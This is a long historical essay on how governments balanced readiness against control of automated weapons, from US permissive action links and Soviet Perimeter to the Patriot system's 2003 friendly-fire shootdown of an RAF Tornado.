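The early locks were fairly crude. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief trying one every ten seconds would find the right one in about 14 hours on average. Later locks disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. With a six-digit code and a limit of ten guesses, a thief's chance of success would be 1 in 100,000. Someone who understood the weapon might also have wired around an early lock. Designers responded by burying the lock deeper in the weapon, and later by adding a protective skin that ruins the weapon if anyone cuts into it.

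Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, ranked the tasks for locks on nuclear weapons by difficulty in a May 1962 memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The easiest was guarding against "an individual psychotic". Meeting the legal and political requirements for American control of weapons abroad was harder, and preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in battle was harder still. Wiesner thought locks could not fully protect a weapon seized by an organised group or a foreign power until engineers found a way to make it destroy itself if tampered with.

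A permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, could stop a pilot or a missile crew, American or allied, but not a rogue general who controlled the codes. Feaver and Geers point out that advance permission to fire could not work if a PAL physically blocked the weapons. Commanders with that permission would therefore need the codes, so locks offered little protection against them.

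### American bombs on allied aircraft

It is unclear who first thought of putting locks on nuclear weapons. The online Citizendium article *Permissive Action Link* cites evidence that Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, had the idea in 1957 or 1958 but did not pursue it. The political pressure for locks came from Congress. In November and December 1960, members of its atomic energy committee toured nuclear bases from Britain to Turkey. Their advisers included Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

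Agnew and the other visitors found aircraft on the runways with American nuclear bombs on board and German or Turkish pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, the only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The visitors asked him what he would do if the pilot started to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

Wiesner described a similar arrangement in February 1961, at a briefing for the former secretary of state Dean Acheson. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records that two armed F-84F fighter-bombers were ready to take off within five minutes. An American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room, and one American serviceman stood inside the fence with the aircraft. Wiesner said that the allied force could fly off with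 the weapons if it wanted to. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official who had spent six months studying the safety of nuclear weapons, added that a congressman had found the American key to a supposed two-key system hanging on a control-room wall.

The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, explained its fears to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at a closed session in September 1962. According to the transcript from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield called the American role at these bases "just a token custody". He thought that unstable governments and Communist infiltration unnecessarily increased the risk of sabotage and espionage. Agnew had suggested an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control, in case of a seizure or "a Colonel's Revolt". Holifield had also just read that gunmen had put seven bullets through President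 de Gaulle's car. The worry about a revolt had some basis, because when French generals rebelled in Algeria in April 1961, the French government exploded a nuclear test device there, reportedly to keep it out of their hands.

The bases also raised a legal problem, because American law did not allow the government to hand nuclear weapons over to allies. Kennedy wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, and he and Bundy stopped sending more of them to allies until plans for locks were under way. In the State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), John Pender, a lawyer for the department, explained that a lock could not entirely solve the problem, because custody meant that Americans physically guarded the weapon and a lock would not stop an ally from seizing it. But he thought a lock would probably remove the main motive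 for seizing it.

### Kennedy's order

By May 1962 the laboratories had hardware that Wiesner considered good enough for a crash programme. He gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and would have taken until June 1963. The broadest, with a target date of August 1964, covered all weapons for allied forces and all American weapons committed to NATO in Europe, including those based in Britain or meant for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest option and ordered urgent research into better locks. The government asked Congress for $23.3 million.

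The equipment was a compromise. Longer-range missile warheads and most bombs would get an electromechanical lock opened by a numerical code. On bombs where that lock would not fit, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug. The plugs for those bombs, for short-range missiles and for eight-inch artillery shells would stay in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire near the front line.

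The order did not cover SAC's bombers and missiles in the United States, so General Power, SAC's commander, kept his forces free of the new locks. General Horace Wade, one of his subordinates, later recalled worrying that Power "was not stable". If Kennedy's main fear had been a rogue American general, he would probably have started with SAC.

Kennedy's order covered American troops in Europe, and Wiesner had listed unauthorised use by American forces among the dangers. But diplomacy may have mattered as much. Officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department told Holifield's committee that the United States had to treat its own and allied nuclear forces alike. Washington had recently decided not to assign two-stage weapons, the more powerful kind, to allied alert aircraft, and had then withdrawn them from American alert units too. Allies could accept locks more easily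 if American weapons also had them. The order is therefore good evidence that Kennedy's government distrusted its allies, but weaker evidence that it distrusted its own soldiers.

The Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. The following March the lock programme received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

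### What the officers objected to

The Joint Chiefs responded in the spring of 1961 to Stern's proposal to fit locks to nuclear weapons in Europe. According to Pender's memorandum, they argued that absolute security was incompatible with readiness, and that balancing the two involved trust between allies, faith in military discipline, the law and international politics. They thought the military should do most of this weighing, and they were suspicious of anything that might let someone bypass the chain of command. They concluded that the stockpile programme needed no changes.

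The chiefs also asserted that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". Pender replied that this begged the question. A commander who distrusts his communications may fire too early for fear of losing his weapons, or wait too long for an order and lose them. Pender reasoned that an electronic lock with its own radio link could prevent the first mistake. It could also help with the second, since the crew would know that when the weapon unlocked, this was their final warning or even their order to fire. But such a lock was years away. The mechanical lock available in 1961 would mainly guard against allies and accidents, and do little to stop an American commander from firing too soon.

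Lemnitzer took a milder position with Holifield, accepting that locks were useful in some places but opposing a rush to fit them to weapons strictly in American custody. He warned that if a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters, or communications failed, American troops would be left with weapons that did not work. "We can be disarmed in effect," he said. Holifield had some sympathy for this concern. At one base the inspectors had found that contact with NATO's supreme commander in Paris depended on commercial and local telephone lines. Although the committee had promoted the lock, its members thought Kennedy had gone too far, and Holifield saw no need for locks on American ships.

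The Navy had the strongest practical case for an exemption from the locks. No foreign troops had custody of its weapons at sea, the risk of capture was low, and submarines were hard to reach by radio. A lock would have protected mainly against unauthorized use by the crew, and there was a serious chance that the code would not reach a submarine when it was needed.

Wiesner thought the reliability problem was manageable. The locks were simple, and he believed they would not make the weapons themselves less dependable. The danger was that the code might not arrive, which commanders could make less likely by choosing who held it. If necessary, a headquarters could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapons, which would leave readiness and control exactly as they were before the locks. He also argued that any headquarters able to send an order to fire could send a code too.

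That last argument holds only if crews intend to wait for an order, and Stern doubted that they did. He told Acheson that the military was not worried about losing Washington and other top headquarters, because aircraft commanders would "know what to do as loyal Americans" and attack. Pender got a similar impression from the chiefs' papers and found it disconcerting that units in the field seemed likely to use their weapons almost automatically if they thought they were under attack. An officer who expected to fight on without orders would lose a great deal if his weapons needed a code.

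This makes it hard to tell fear that the lock would fail from resentment at being distrusted. Lemnitzer accepted locks where foreigners might reach the weapons, even though telephone lines to allied bases were no better than those to American ones, so unreliable communications cannot fully explain his objection to locks elsewhere. He evidently thought that American officers could be trusted, and that locking their weapons would therefore add risk for little benefit. That is a reasonable judgement, but an officer who was simply offended would have made the same distinction.

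Some evidence suggests that the officers' pride was hurt. The device was originally called a "prescribed action link", and its promoters changed "prescribed" to "permissive", hoping to appease the military. *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 cryptography mailing list discussion, includes the claim that senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order as a sign of distrust. This is plausible, but a comment made more than sixty years later is weak evidence of what generals felt at the time. The chiefs' own mention of faith in military discipline is better evidence, although it shows only that they thought trust should count.

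### The long delay

The programme ran far behind Kennedy's timetable. In 1974 fighting broke out between two NATO members, almost certainly Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. According to the memoirs of Thomas Reed, who became Secretary of the Air Force in 1976, the defense secretary then learned that many American tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and that some commanders in the countries involved wanted to get hold of them. Fitting the remaining locks took about two more years. Even in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap.

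SAC waited longer still. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, its main land-based missile, until it had studied a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bombers and land-based missiles received coded controls only by 1976 or 1977, after officials began to take the threat from insiders more seriously. These devices generally block the release or launch of a weapon, whereas a PAL blocks the circuits inside it. Some bombers may have had a partial safeguard earlier. Stern told Acheson in 1961 that newer bombs would not work without something sent with the attack order, but censors have removed the description of it.

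Ballistic missile submarines were the last to get a coded control, which the Navy added in about 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's order. Until then, a launch required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew, but no code from outside. This protected well against one mad officer, but much less well against a crew that acted together.

### Eight zeros

The best-known story about these delays concerns the Minuteman force. A launch already required two officers in an underground control centre to turn their keys, and normally a second centre had to agree. An eight-digit unlocking code was supposed to add another barrier. Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that SAC had set the code to eight zeros. He said that crews, following their launch checklist, had to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. Blair wrote that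 this lasted until 1977, and that McNamara was outraged to learn of it decades later.

In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, and it named Blair as the source of the claim. Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer and remembered a specific step in the checklist, but he was relying mainly on memory. The Air Force had access to the records but also an obvious interest in denying the story, and it released no checklist from the period that would settle the matter.

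The two statements may be compatible. If the coded control was not yet working in the early 1970s, the zeros could have been the neutral setting of an inactive panel, with no code to enable anything. This is only a guess, but it would fit the date of 1976 or 1977 for working controls on strategic missiles. It would also make the story less scandalous, since SAC would have been slow to adopt a lock rather than secretly defeating one. In either case, Minuteman crews would not have needed a secret code to launch, and the safeguards would have been keys, procedures and the crew members' checks on one another.

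If Blair was right in every detail, Strategic Air Command put readiness ahead of control even after civilians thought they had settled the question. A president who orders a lock must also find out who knows the code, and that is harder than inspecting the hardware.

### Britain trusted its officers

Britain mostly did without such locks on its own weapons. The Royal Air Force's WE.177 bomb, in service until 1998, had an arming switch that used a small cylindrical key like a bicycle lock's. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that a person could open the cover with a coin, set the bomb's explosive power with an Allen key, and then arm it by giving the cylindrical key a quarter turn. The bomb required no code or second key. Guards and procedures were supposed to keep unauthorised people away.

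In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, told Defence Secretary Denis Healey that British nuclear weapons needed PALs. In government files found by *Newsnight*, the Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders in difficult circumstances. This objection shows resentment much more plainly than anything Lemnitzer said to Congress, because it concerns the officers' honour rather than the lock's reliability. The Navy prevailed, and neither it nor the RAF fitted PALs.

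British missile submarines could also fire without a code from London, at least when *Newsnight* investigated in 2007. Several people on board had to cooperate, and they were supposed to act only on an authenticated order, but no device in London could physically stop them if they agreed to launch. Besides pride, the Navy had a practical reason for this arrangement, because Britain normally keeps only one missile submarine on patrol and a single missing code could disable its entire deterrent. The United States has many submarines at sea, along with bombers and land-based missiles, so it would lose a smaller share of its deterrent if one boat failed to respond.

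The letters of last resort depend on the same trust. A new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four submarines, and each boat carries its letter in a safe. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The prime minister can reportedly order him to retaliate or not, leave the decision to him, or tell him to put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

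This is a form of pre-delegation, but while Eisenhower told his commanders when they could fire, a British prime minister may be telling a commander not to. Nobody outside the submarine could enforce that instruction. A lock would not help much, because the unlocking code would have to be in the safe with the letter in case the letter authorised retaliation, and a commander willing to ignore the letter could take the code. A government that wants its submarines to be able to retaliate after its own destruction has to trust someone on board.

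### Who got their way

Commanders generally chose readiness over control for weapons in their own hands, but accepted control where foreigners were the main concern. Kennedy overruled them on NATO's weapons, although his order took more than a decade to carry out fully. Civilian leaders did not require comparable locks for SAC's forces until the mid-1970s, or for American submarines until the 1990s. The British government also considered requiring locks, but sided with the Navy, which opposed them.

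These disputes fit poorly with the idea that officers oppose automation mainly because they distrust machines. The lock was a simple device, and people still decided whether to fire. Lemnitzer feared that it would leave his forces helpless if communications failed, but he did not suggest that an enemy might tamper with it or that its makers might keep secret control of it. An enemy could have exploited the lock by destroying the headquarters that held the codes. Much of the resistance is what we would expect from officers protecting their discretion, but officers worried about reliability would also have resisted, and that worry was justified in 1962, when orders travelled over public telephone lines.

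## The Soviet launch system: automation that kept a crew

Soviet leaders also had to choose between trusting distant officers and risking that nobody would answer an attack. They kept tighter central control than the Americans, and from the late 1960s they increasingly built that control into machines. But there is no good evidence that they ever automated the decision to launch, even in Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand.

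### General Pliyev's warheads

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear weapons and almost 43,000 troops to Cuba, under General Issa Pliyev. Only Moscow could order the use of the medium-range missiles that threatened American cities. But Pliyev's forces also had 98 tactical warheads for use against an American landing: 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets, and six aircraft bombs. An invasion might have cut Pliyev's communications before he could ask permission to use these tactical weapons.

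On 8 September the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order letting commanders in Cuba decide for themselves to use the tactical weapons if the Americans attacked and the commanders could not reach Moscow. The terms resembled Eisenhower's instructions to his own commanders. Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky never signed the order, and historians disagree about whether he gave permission some other way. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given it orally before the commanders left for Cuba, and other veterans agreed. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) concluded that Pliyev never had the authority and could not even order troops to release warheads from storage.

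Cables from late October show Moscow tightening its control. On 22 October, the day President Kennedy announced that he knew about the missiles, Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion, but without the missile division or any nuclear warheads. According to Kramer, Pliyev cabled back on 26 October that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, apparently adding that Fidel Castro wanted him to prepare for a nuclear strike. He asked Moscow to approve the move and to let him ready the tactical missiles for launch if the Americans landed, but Moscow refused both requests. The next day, Malinovsky sent a one-sentence order, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962). It "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev could not use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow, and it listed the cruise missiles, the Lunas and the aircraft.

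The National Security Archive (2013), which published many of these documents, took the ban as indirect evidence that commanders believed they already had permission. But the ban makes just as much sense as a reply to Pliyev's request, and the word "confirm" suggests that he had heard the rule before. Kramer has the better case on formal authority, since the only written permission is an unsigned draft. But Kramer also found that the weapons in Cuba had no technical safeguards, so preventing their use depended entirely on orders and the troops' cooperation. The National Security Archive thought that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons against a landing, whatever their written orders allowed.

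Moscow still planned to leave tactical warheads in Cuba, so Soviet troops unloaded more of them from a ship on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October. The government wanted the weapons available but feared that someone would use them too soon. That fear became reasonable on 27 October, when Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, although their rules allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft. Khrushchev at first believed, wrongly, that Castro had ordered it.

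Castro worried Moscow more than Pliyev did. Khrushchev had seriously considered giving Castro command of Soviet forces on the island, including the Lunas and the bombers. At the height of the crisis, Castro urged the Soviet Union to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded. Even after that, Khrushchev's envoy Anastas Mikoyan proposed gradually handing the remaining weapons to the Cuban army. He changed his mind in November, after Castro ordered Cuban gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan told Castro that an "unpublished law", which he had probably made up, forbade the transfer. The last warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

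### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines sailed towards Cuba that October, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American destroyers cornered one of them, B-59, and their crews, who did not know about the torpedo, dropped practice depth charges to make it surface.

The best-known account, in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board. Orlov remembered that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted, could not reach Moscow and lost his temper. Savitsky ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then calmed down, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

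Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different version in 2012. In his account, B-59 had already surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannons nearby. Savitsky thought the war had started and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo crew.

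Neither Ketov, who was not aboard B-59, nor Orlov was on the tower. Arkhipov was, but his 1997 account left out his own part and did not say that anyone had called for the nuclear torpedo. He raised the possibility only as a hypothetical, saying that a blinded captain might have dived by instinct and used his weapons in the belief that he was under attack. The National Security Archive concluded in 2022 that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the torpedo, and counted crew members Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov among those who confirmed it. Peace News interpreted the same two men's accounts as supporting Orlov's version, in which the order came while the submarine was still underwater. The accounts agree that Savitsky called for the torpedo and that he stopped, but differ on when and why.

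His authority is equally unclear. Peace News says he needed the consent of two other senior officers. On a different submarine, a security officer reportedly warned the captain that the torpedo could not be armed without permission from headquarters. The officer may have meant that the rules forbade it or that a lock prevented it.

People often cite B-59 as a reason to keep humans in the loop, since Arkhipov may have prevented a nuclear war by noticing what the Americans were really doing. But the danger also came from a human, and a device that required a code from Moscow would have stopped Savitsky however angry or frightened he was. The incident probably had no influence on later Soviet policy, because the submarine commanders left it out of the report they drafted for their superiors that December and kept the story quiet for decades.

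### Central control of the missiles

Kramer argued that Pliyev's request and Castro's cable strengthened the Soviet leadership's determination to keep all nuclear decisions in Moscow and to back up procedures with technical devices against unauthorised launch. He did not think they were the only or even the most important influence. The leadership also kept control of nuclear weapons intended for its Warsaw Pact allies. East European armies received aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but Soviet troops kept the warheads in bunkers that no East European officer could enter. The Soviet Union therefore mostly avoided needing the kind of lock that the Americans looked for after putting bombs on allied aircraft.

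The Soviet Union at first relied on a similar separation for its own missiles. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how a special branch of the defence ministry kept the warheads in storage while the early missiles stood on duty without them. Without a warhead, a missile crew could not start a nuclear war. This protection ended in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union deployed silo-based missiles that had to be ready to fire quickly. The special branch now installed the warheads and handed the armed missiles over to the crews.

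Central control therefore had to come from the command network. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, introduced an automated system called Signal and then improved versions of it. These allowed the General Staff in Moscow to block missiles remotely and, eventually, to send launch commands directly to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes two launch methods. In one, which resembles the American system, crews receive codes and carry out the order. In the other, the General Staff can launch the missiles without the crews.

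In peacetime, Podvig writes, the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. The leadership must first issue a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for such an order. If the warning system reports an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call, which in Soviet times probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send the preliminary command from portable terminals, the Russian "nuclear suitcases". The General Staff then waits for proof, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders decide whether to launch. Podvig reports that they might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident and not launched.

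According to Gennady Khromov, a former Soviet defence official whom Podvig interviewed in 2002, the designers required the probability of an unauthorised launch to be about as low as that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test could have shown that they met this standard, but it does show how seriously they took the risk.

Distrust of crews explains the blocks better than it explains direct launch commands. A block does nothing to make a force more ready, but a direct command gets around a crew that is dead or whose regimental headquarters no longer exists, as well as one that refuses to fire. In the late 1960s a government commission recommended that the Soviet Union be able to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, which required orders that could get through despite the damage. Fear that the force would fail to act would probably have led to much the same network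 even if every crew had been reliable.

Central control also makes the people at the centre more dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists says the General Staff has the codes and can launch with or without the politicians' permission. Podvig says the preliminary command needs the national leadership's approval. Both may be right, if the Federation is describing what the generals can do and Podvig what the rules allow. In that case, central control protected the Soviet Union much better against a rogue missile crew than against a conspiracy among its most senior officers.

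### How Perimeter worked

All of this depended on leaders being alive to issue orders. Perimeter was the Soviet answer to a strike that killed them. Colonel Valery Yarynich, one of the people who worked on it, was a communications specialist in the Strategic Rocket Forces who had tested whether a radio signal could get out of a command post deep inside a mountain. The next year he received the job of perfecting Perimeter, which West Hawaii Today (2012) described as a troubled and "partially automatic" system. He later wrote a book on nuclear command that is the source of much of what outsiders know about these procedures.

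Perimeter did nothing until the leadership switched it on with a preliminary command. In Podvig's account, this command also gave at least one reserve command post permission to issue a launch order. Before issuing the order, the post had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that it had lost both the country's leaders and the General Staff's main command centre. Since the preliminary command did not itself launch anything, leaders could send it fairly early in a crisis.

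The duty crew, according to a post on the political website Daily Kos (2009), consisted of three or four officers in a concrete globe buried outside Moscow. They had three questions to answer:

- Had the leadership turned the system on?
- Had all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders stopped?
- Did seismic and other sensors show nuclear strikes?

If the answer to all three was yes, the crew could launch. This account is secondhand, but it agrees well with Podvig's description. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a magazine article on the system, said that one man with a launch button had the final authority.

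The crew launched command rockets so that it did not have to contact the surviving missile bases, which an attack might have made impossible. Rijmenants (2010), summarising an interview with the former Central Committee official Vitalii Kataev, describes these rockets as well-hidden, heavily protected missiles stationed near groups of ordinary missile silos. Once in near space, a command rocket broadcast launch orders to the missiles assigned to it. Podvig adds that the orders went straight to individual silos, bypassing every level in between. Smith (2009), in *the dead hand*, dates a test launch of the system to 13 November 1984.

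Perimeter automated the transmission of the launch order, so the officers in the bunker could refuse it but those at the silos could not. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer who revealed the first details of the system in 1993, wrote that the command rockets could launch virtually the entire Russian missile force "without human intervention". Many readers took this to mean that a computer would decide to launch. Pavel Podvig replied in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) that launching missiles without their local crews had little or nothing to do with an automatic response, and that Perimeter had never had one.

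The largest gap in the story is how far the bunker crew could act on its own judgement. Podvig writes that no outsider knows this. If the crew's orders were to launch whenever all three conditions held, it had little more discretion than American commanders had under the old Furtherance orders.

The crew's discretion matters most when a single accident could meet both launch conditions. Suppose that during one tense month there is a 1% chance that a technical fault cuts all contact with Moscow, and a 0.1% chance that the sensors report explosions that did not happen. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. Now add a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single weapon explodes in Moscow by accident. That would both destroy the leadership and set off the sensors, so the total risk would be about 11 times higher. These figures are invented, but Soviet leaders apparently thought they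 might choose not to retaliate after such an accident. An experienced officer might notice that only one bomb had gone off, but an automatic system would check for this only if its designers had thought of it.

### The automatic version

Soviet officials considered removing the crew. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, listed ways to make the strategic forces more effective and complained that colleagues had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Senior commanders would switch it on in a crisis and notify the adversary. Podvig published the document in 2006. His later study found that the idea had too little support among the leadership and that the command system never worked this way.

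Some former officials remembered it differently. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed many of them for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon. Kataev told them that the Dead Hand was one of two ways of triggering the command rockets. Smith took the interviews to mean that the system may have been fully automatic, though they also include doubts about its reliability and even about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Belyakov's complaint is better evidence than these memories, because he apparently ran the department where Kataev worked and would hardly have asked in 1985 for something already in service. Someone could still have built it later.

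It is harder to establish why Soviet planners rejected full automation. According to the Daily Kos post, they drew up designs for it but backed off because they thought it too risky to entrust the launch decision to computers. "Too risky" could mean several things.

Fear of error is the most likely reason the Soviets kept a crew. Their early-warning system had recently failed. On the night of 26 September 1983, its satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false. That fault alone could not have triggered Perimeter, which also required evidence of explosions. But it might reasonably have made Soviet leaders doubt other sensor systems. RAND later treated a false indication from the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

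Soviet leaders may also have feared losing control of a system that worked exactly as designed. If they had switched it on and then lost contact, even briefly, they could not have stopped it. An enemy might have subverted it with faked signals, but the known accounts of the decision do not mention this danger. The argument that planners feared a disloyal machine therefore rests on what they could have worried about.

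The evidence of moral reluctance is more vivid. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1972 exercise in which officers told the Soviet leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and wanted to be sure that this was only an exercise. But Brezhnev died in 1982, three years before Belyakov's complaint. A leader who is reluctant to launch missiles himself may also have as much reason to welcome a machine that does it for him as to forbid one.

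The Soviet Union may also have kept the crew because full automation offered little extra benefit. Perimeter already allowed it to retaliate after losing its leaders. Full automation would only have removed the risk that the bunker crew would refuse or make a mistake, and the government may not have thought this a serious danger. The proposal also required telling the enemy about the system, since a secret system could not deter anyone. Johnson explains the economist Thomas Schelling's theory that the more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing whether its opponent has the nerve to fire. Announcing a doomsday machine would have been a sharp break for the Soviet Union, which had not even tried to explain its ordinary launch procedures to the United States.

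### A reason to wait

Yarynich, who did not consider Perimeter reckless, told *Wired* that it was meant to restrain the Soviet leadership. Another Soviet veteran, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told the magazine the same and said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes both men's remarks.

The argument is that Perimeter eases the pressure on a leader to fire before he knows whether a warning is real. He feels that pressure because missiles may land within minutes, and if they kill him, nobody may be able to order a response. With Perimeter, he can send the preliminary command and wait, knowing that the bunker crew will retaliate for him if the attack is real and that nothing will happen if the alarm is false. Podvig's account of Soviet strategy supports this, since he finds little of the usual pressure to use missiles before losing them. One document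 suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

The argument is sound up to a point, but a leader will wait only if he believes the system will work after his death, and some former officials doubted that it would. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov were also defending a system that their own side had built, and nobody knows how a Soviet leader would have behaved in a real crisis. Perimeter also carries a risk, because once the leadership has switched it on in a crisis, a handful of officers can start a nuclear war if their instruments are wrong.

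The system did not need full automation, because a crew that would reliably act gave the leadership nearly the same reassurance and could still stop if the evidence looked wrong. In effect, the state pre-delegated launch authority to a few officers whom it had selected for the task and placed in a bunker where instruments would show whether the conditions held. Although Soviet leaders distrusted missile crews enough to build machines that could block or bypass them, they trusted these three or four officers with the whole arsenal.

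### What Russia has stated since 2011

Russia announced in 2011 that it had reactivated Perimeter, according to Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021). Russia insists that a human is always in control, and says the same about Poseidon, a nuclear-capable uncrewed underwater vehicle that President Putin announced in 2018. Viktor Yesin, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, later told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was working and "has even been improved" (quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*), though he did not speak for the government. Some media reports claim that the system now uses AI, as Johnson noted, but they are weak evidence about one of the most secret systems in Russia.

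Russian doctrine has moved towards faster decisions. Since 2020 it has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to data showing a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant partly to keep an attacker guessing and that the basic procedures have probably stayed the same. If Russia came to rely on firing on warning, Perimeter would no longer give its leaders much reason to wait.

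Nobody outside Russia can check whether the bunker still has a crew, or what orders the crew has. The official claim of human control is slightly more believable than it might seem, because an automatic system deters only if the enemy knows it is automatic. A government that had built one to frighten Washington would have little reason to deny it. But it might still deny it to avoid alarming everyone else, and the claim could be technically true if a leader flips a switch at the start of a crisis and has no part in what follows.

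## Patriot missile batteries after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has been used in several wars, whereas nobody has seen Perimeter work in one, so how Perimeter's crew would behave is largely guesswork. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles killed three airmen from their own side, two British and one American. Commanders restricted the batteries twice while the war was still going on, so the episode is an unusually direct record of what armed forces do when they stop trusting an automated weapon.

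### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. When the radar detects an object, the computer compares its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria, then shows the crew a symbol for what the object appears to be. It might be an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew adds what it knows from other sources and considers whether the rules of engagement allow it to fire.

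A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode launches only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticised the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence the computer's decisions.

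One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had little need to tell friend from foe at that altitude, and the United States would have accepted a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot had to operate in lower and much busier skies. Early studies that Hawley worked on found that the automatic mode handled ambiguous aircraft poorly, and the Army advised against using it when it fielded Patriot in January 1984.

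That restraint lasted until the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for crews to work through each step themselves. The Army lifted its restriction and crews switched to automatic mode, although the weakness behind the restriction remained. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none of them. The Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, and then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this course, but he could not persuade the system's developers.

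### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

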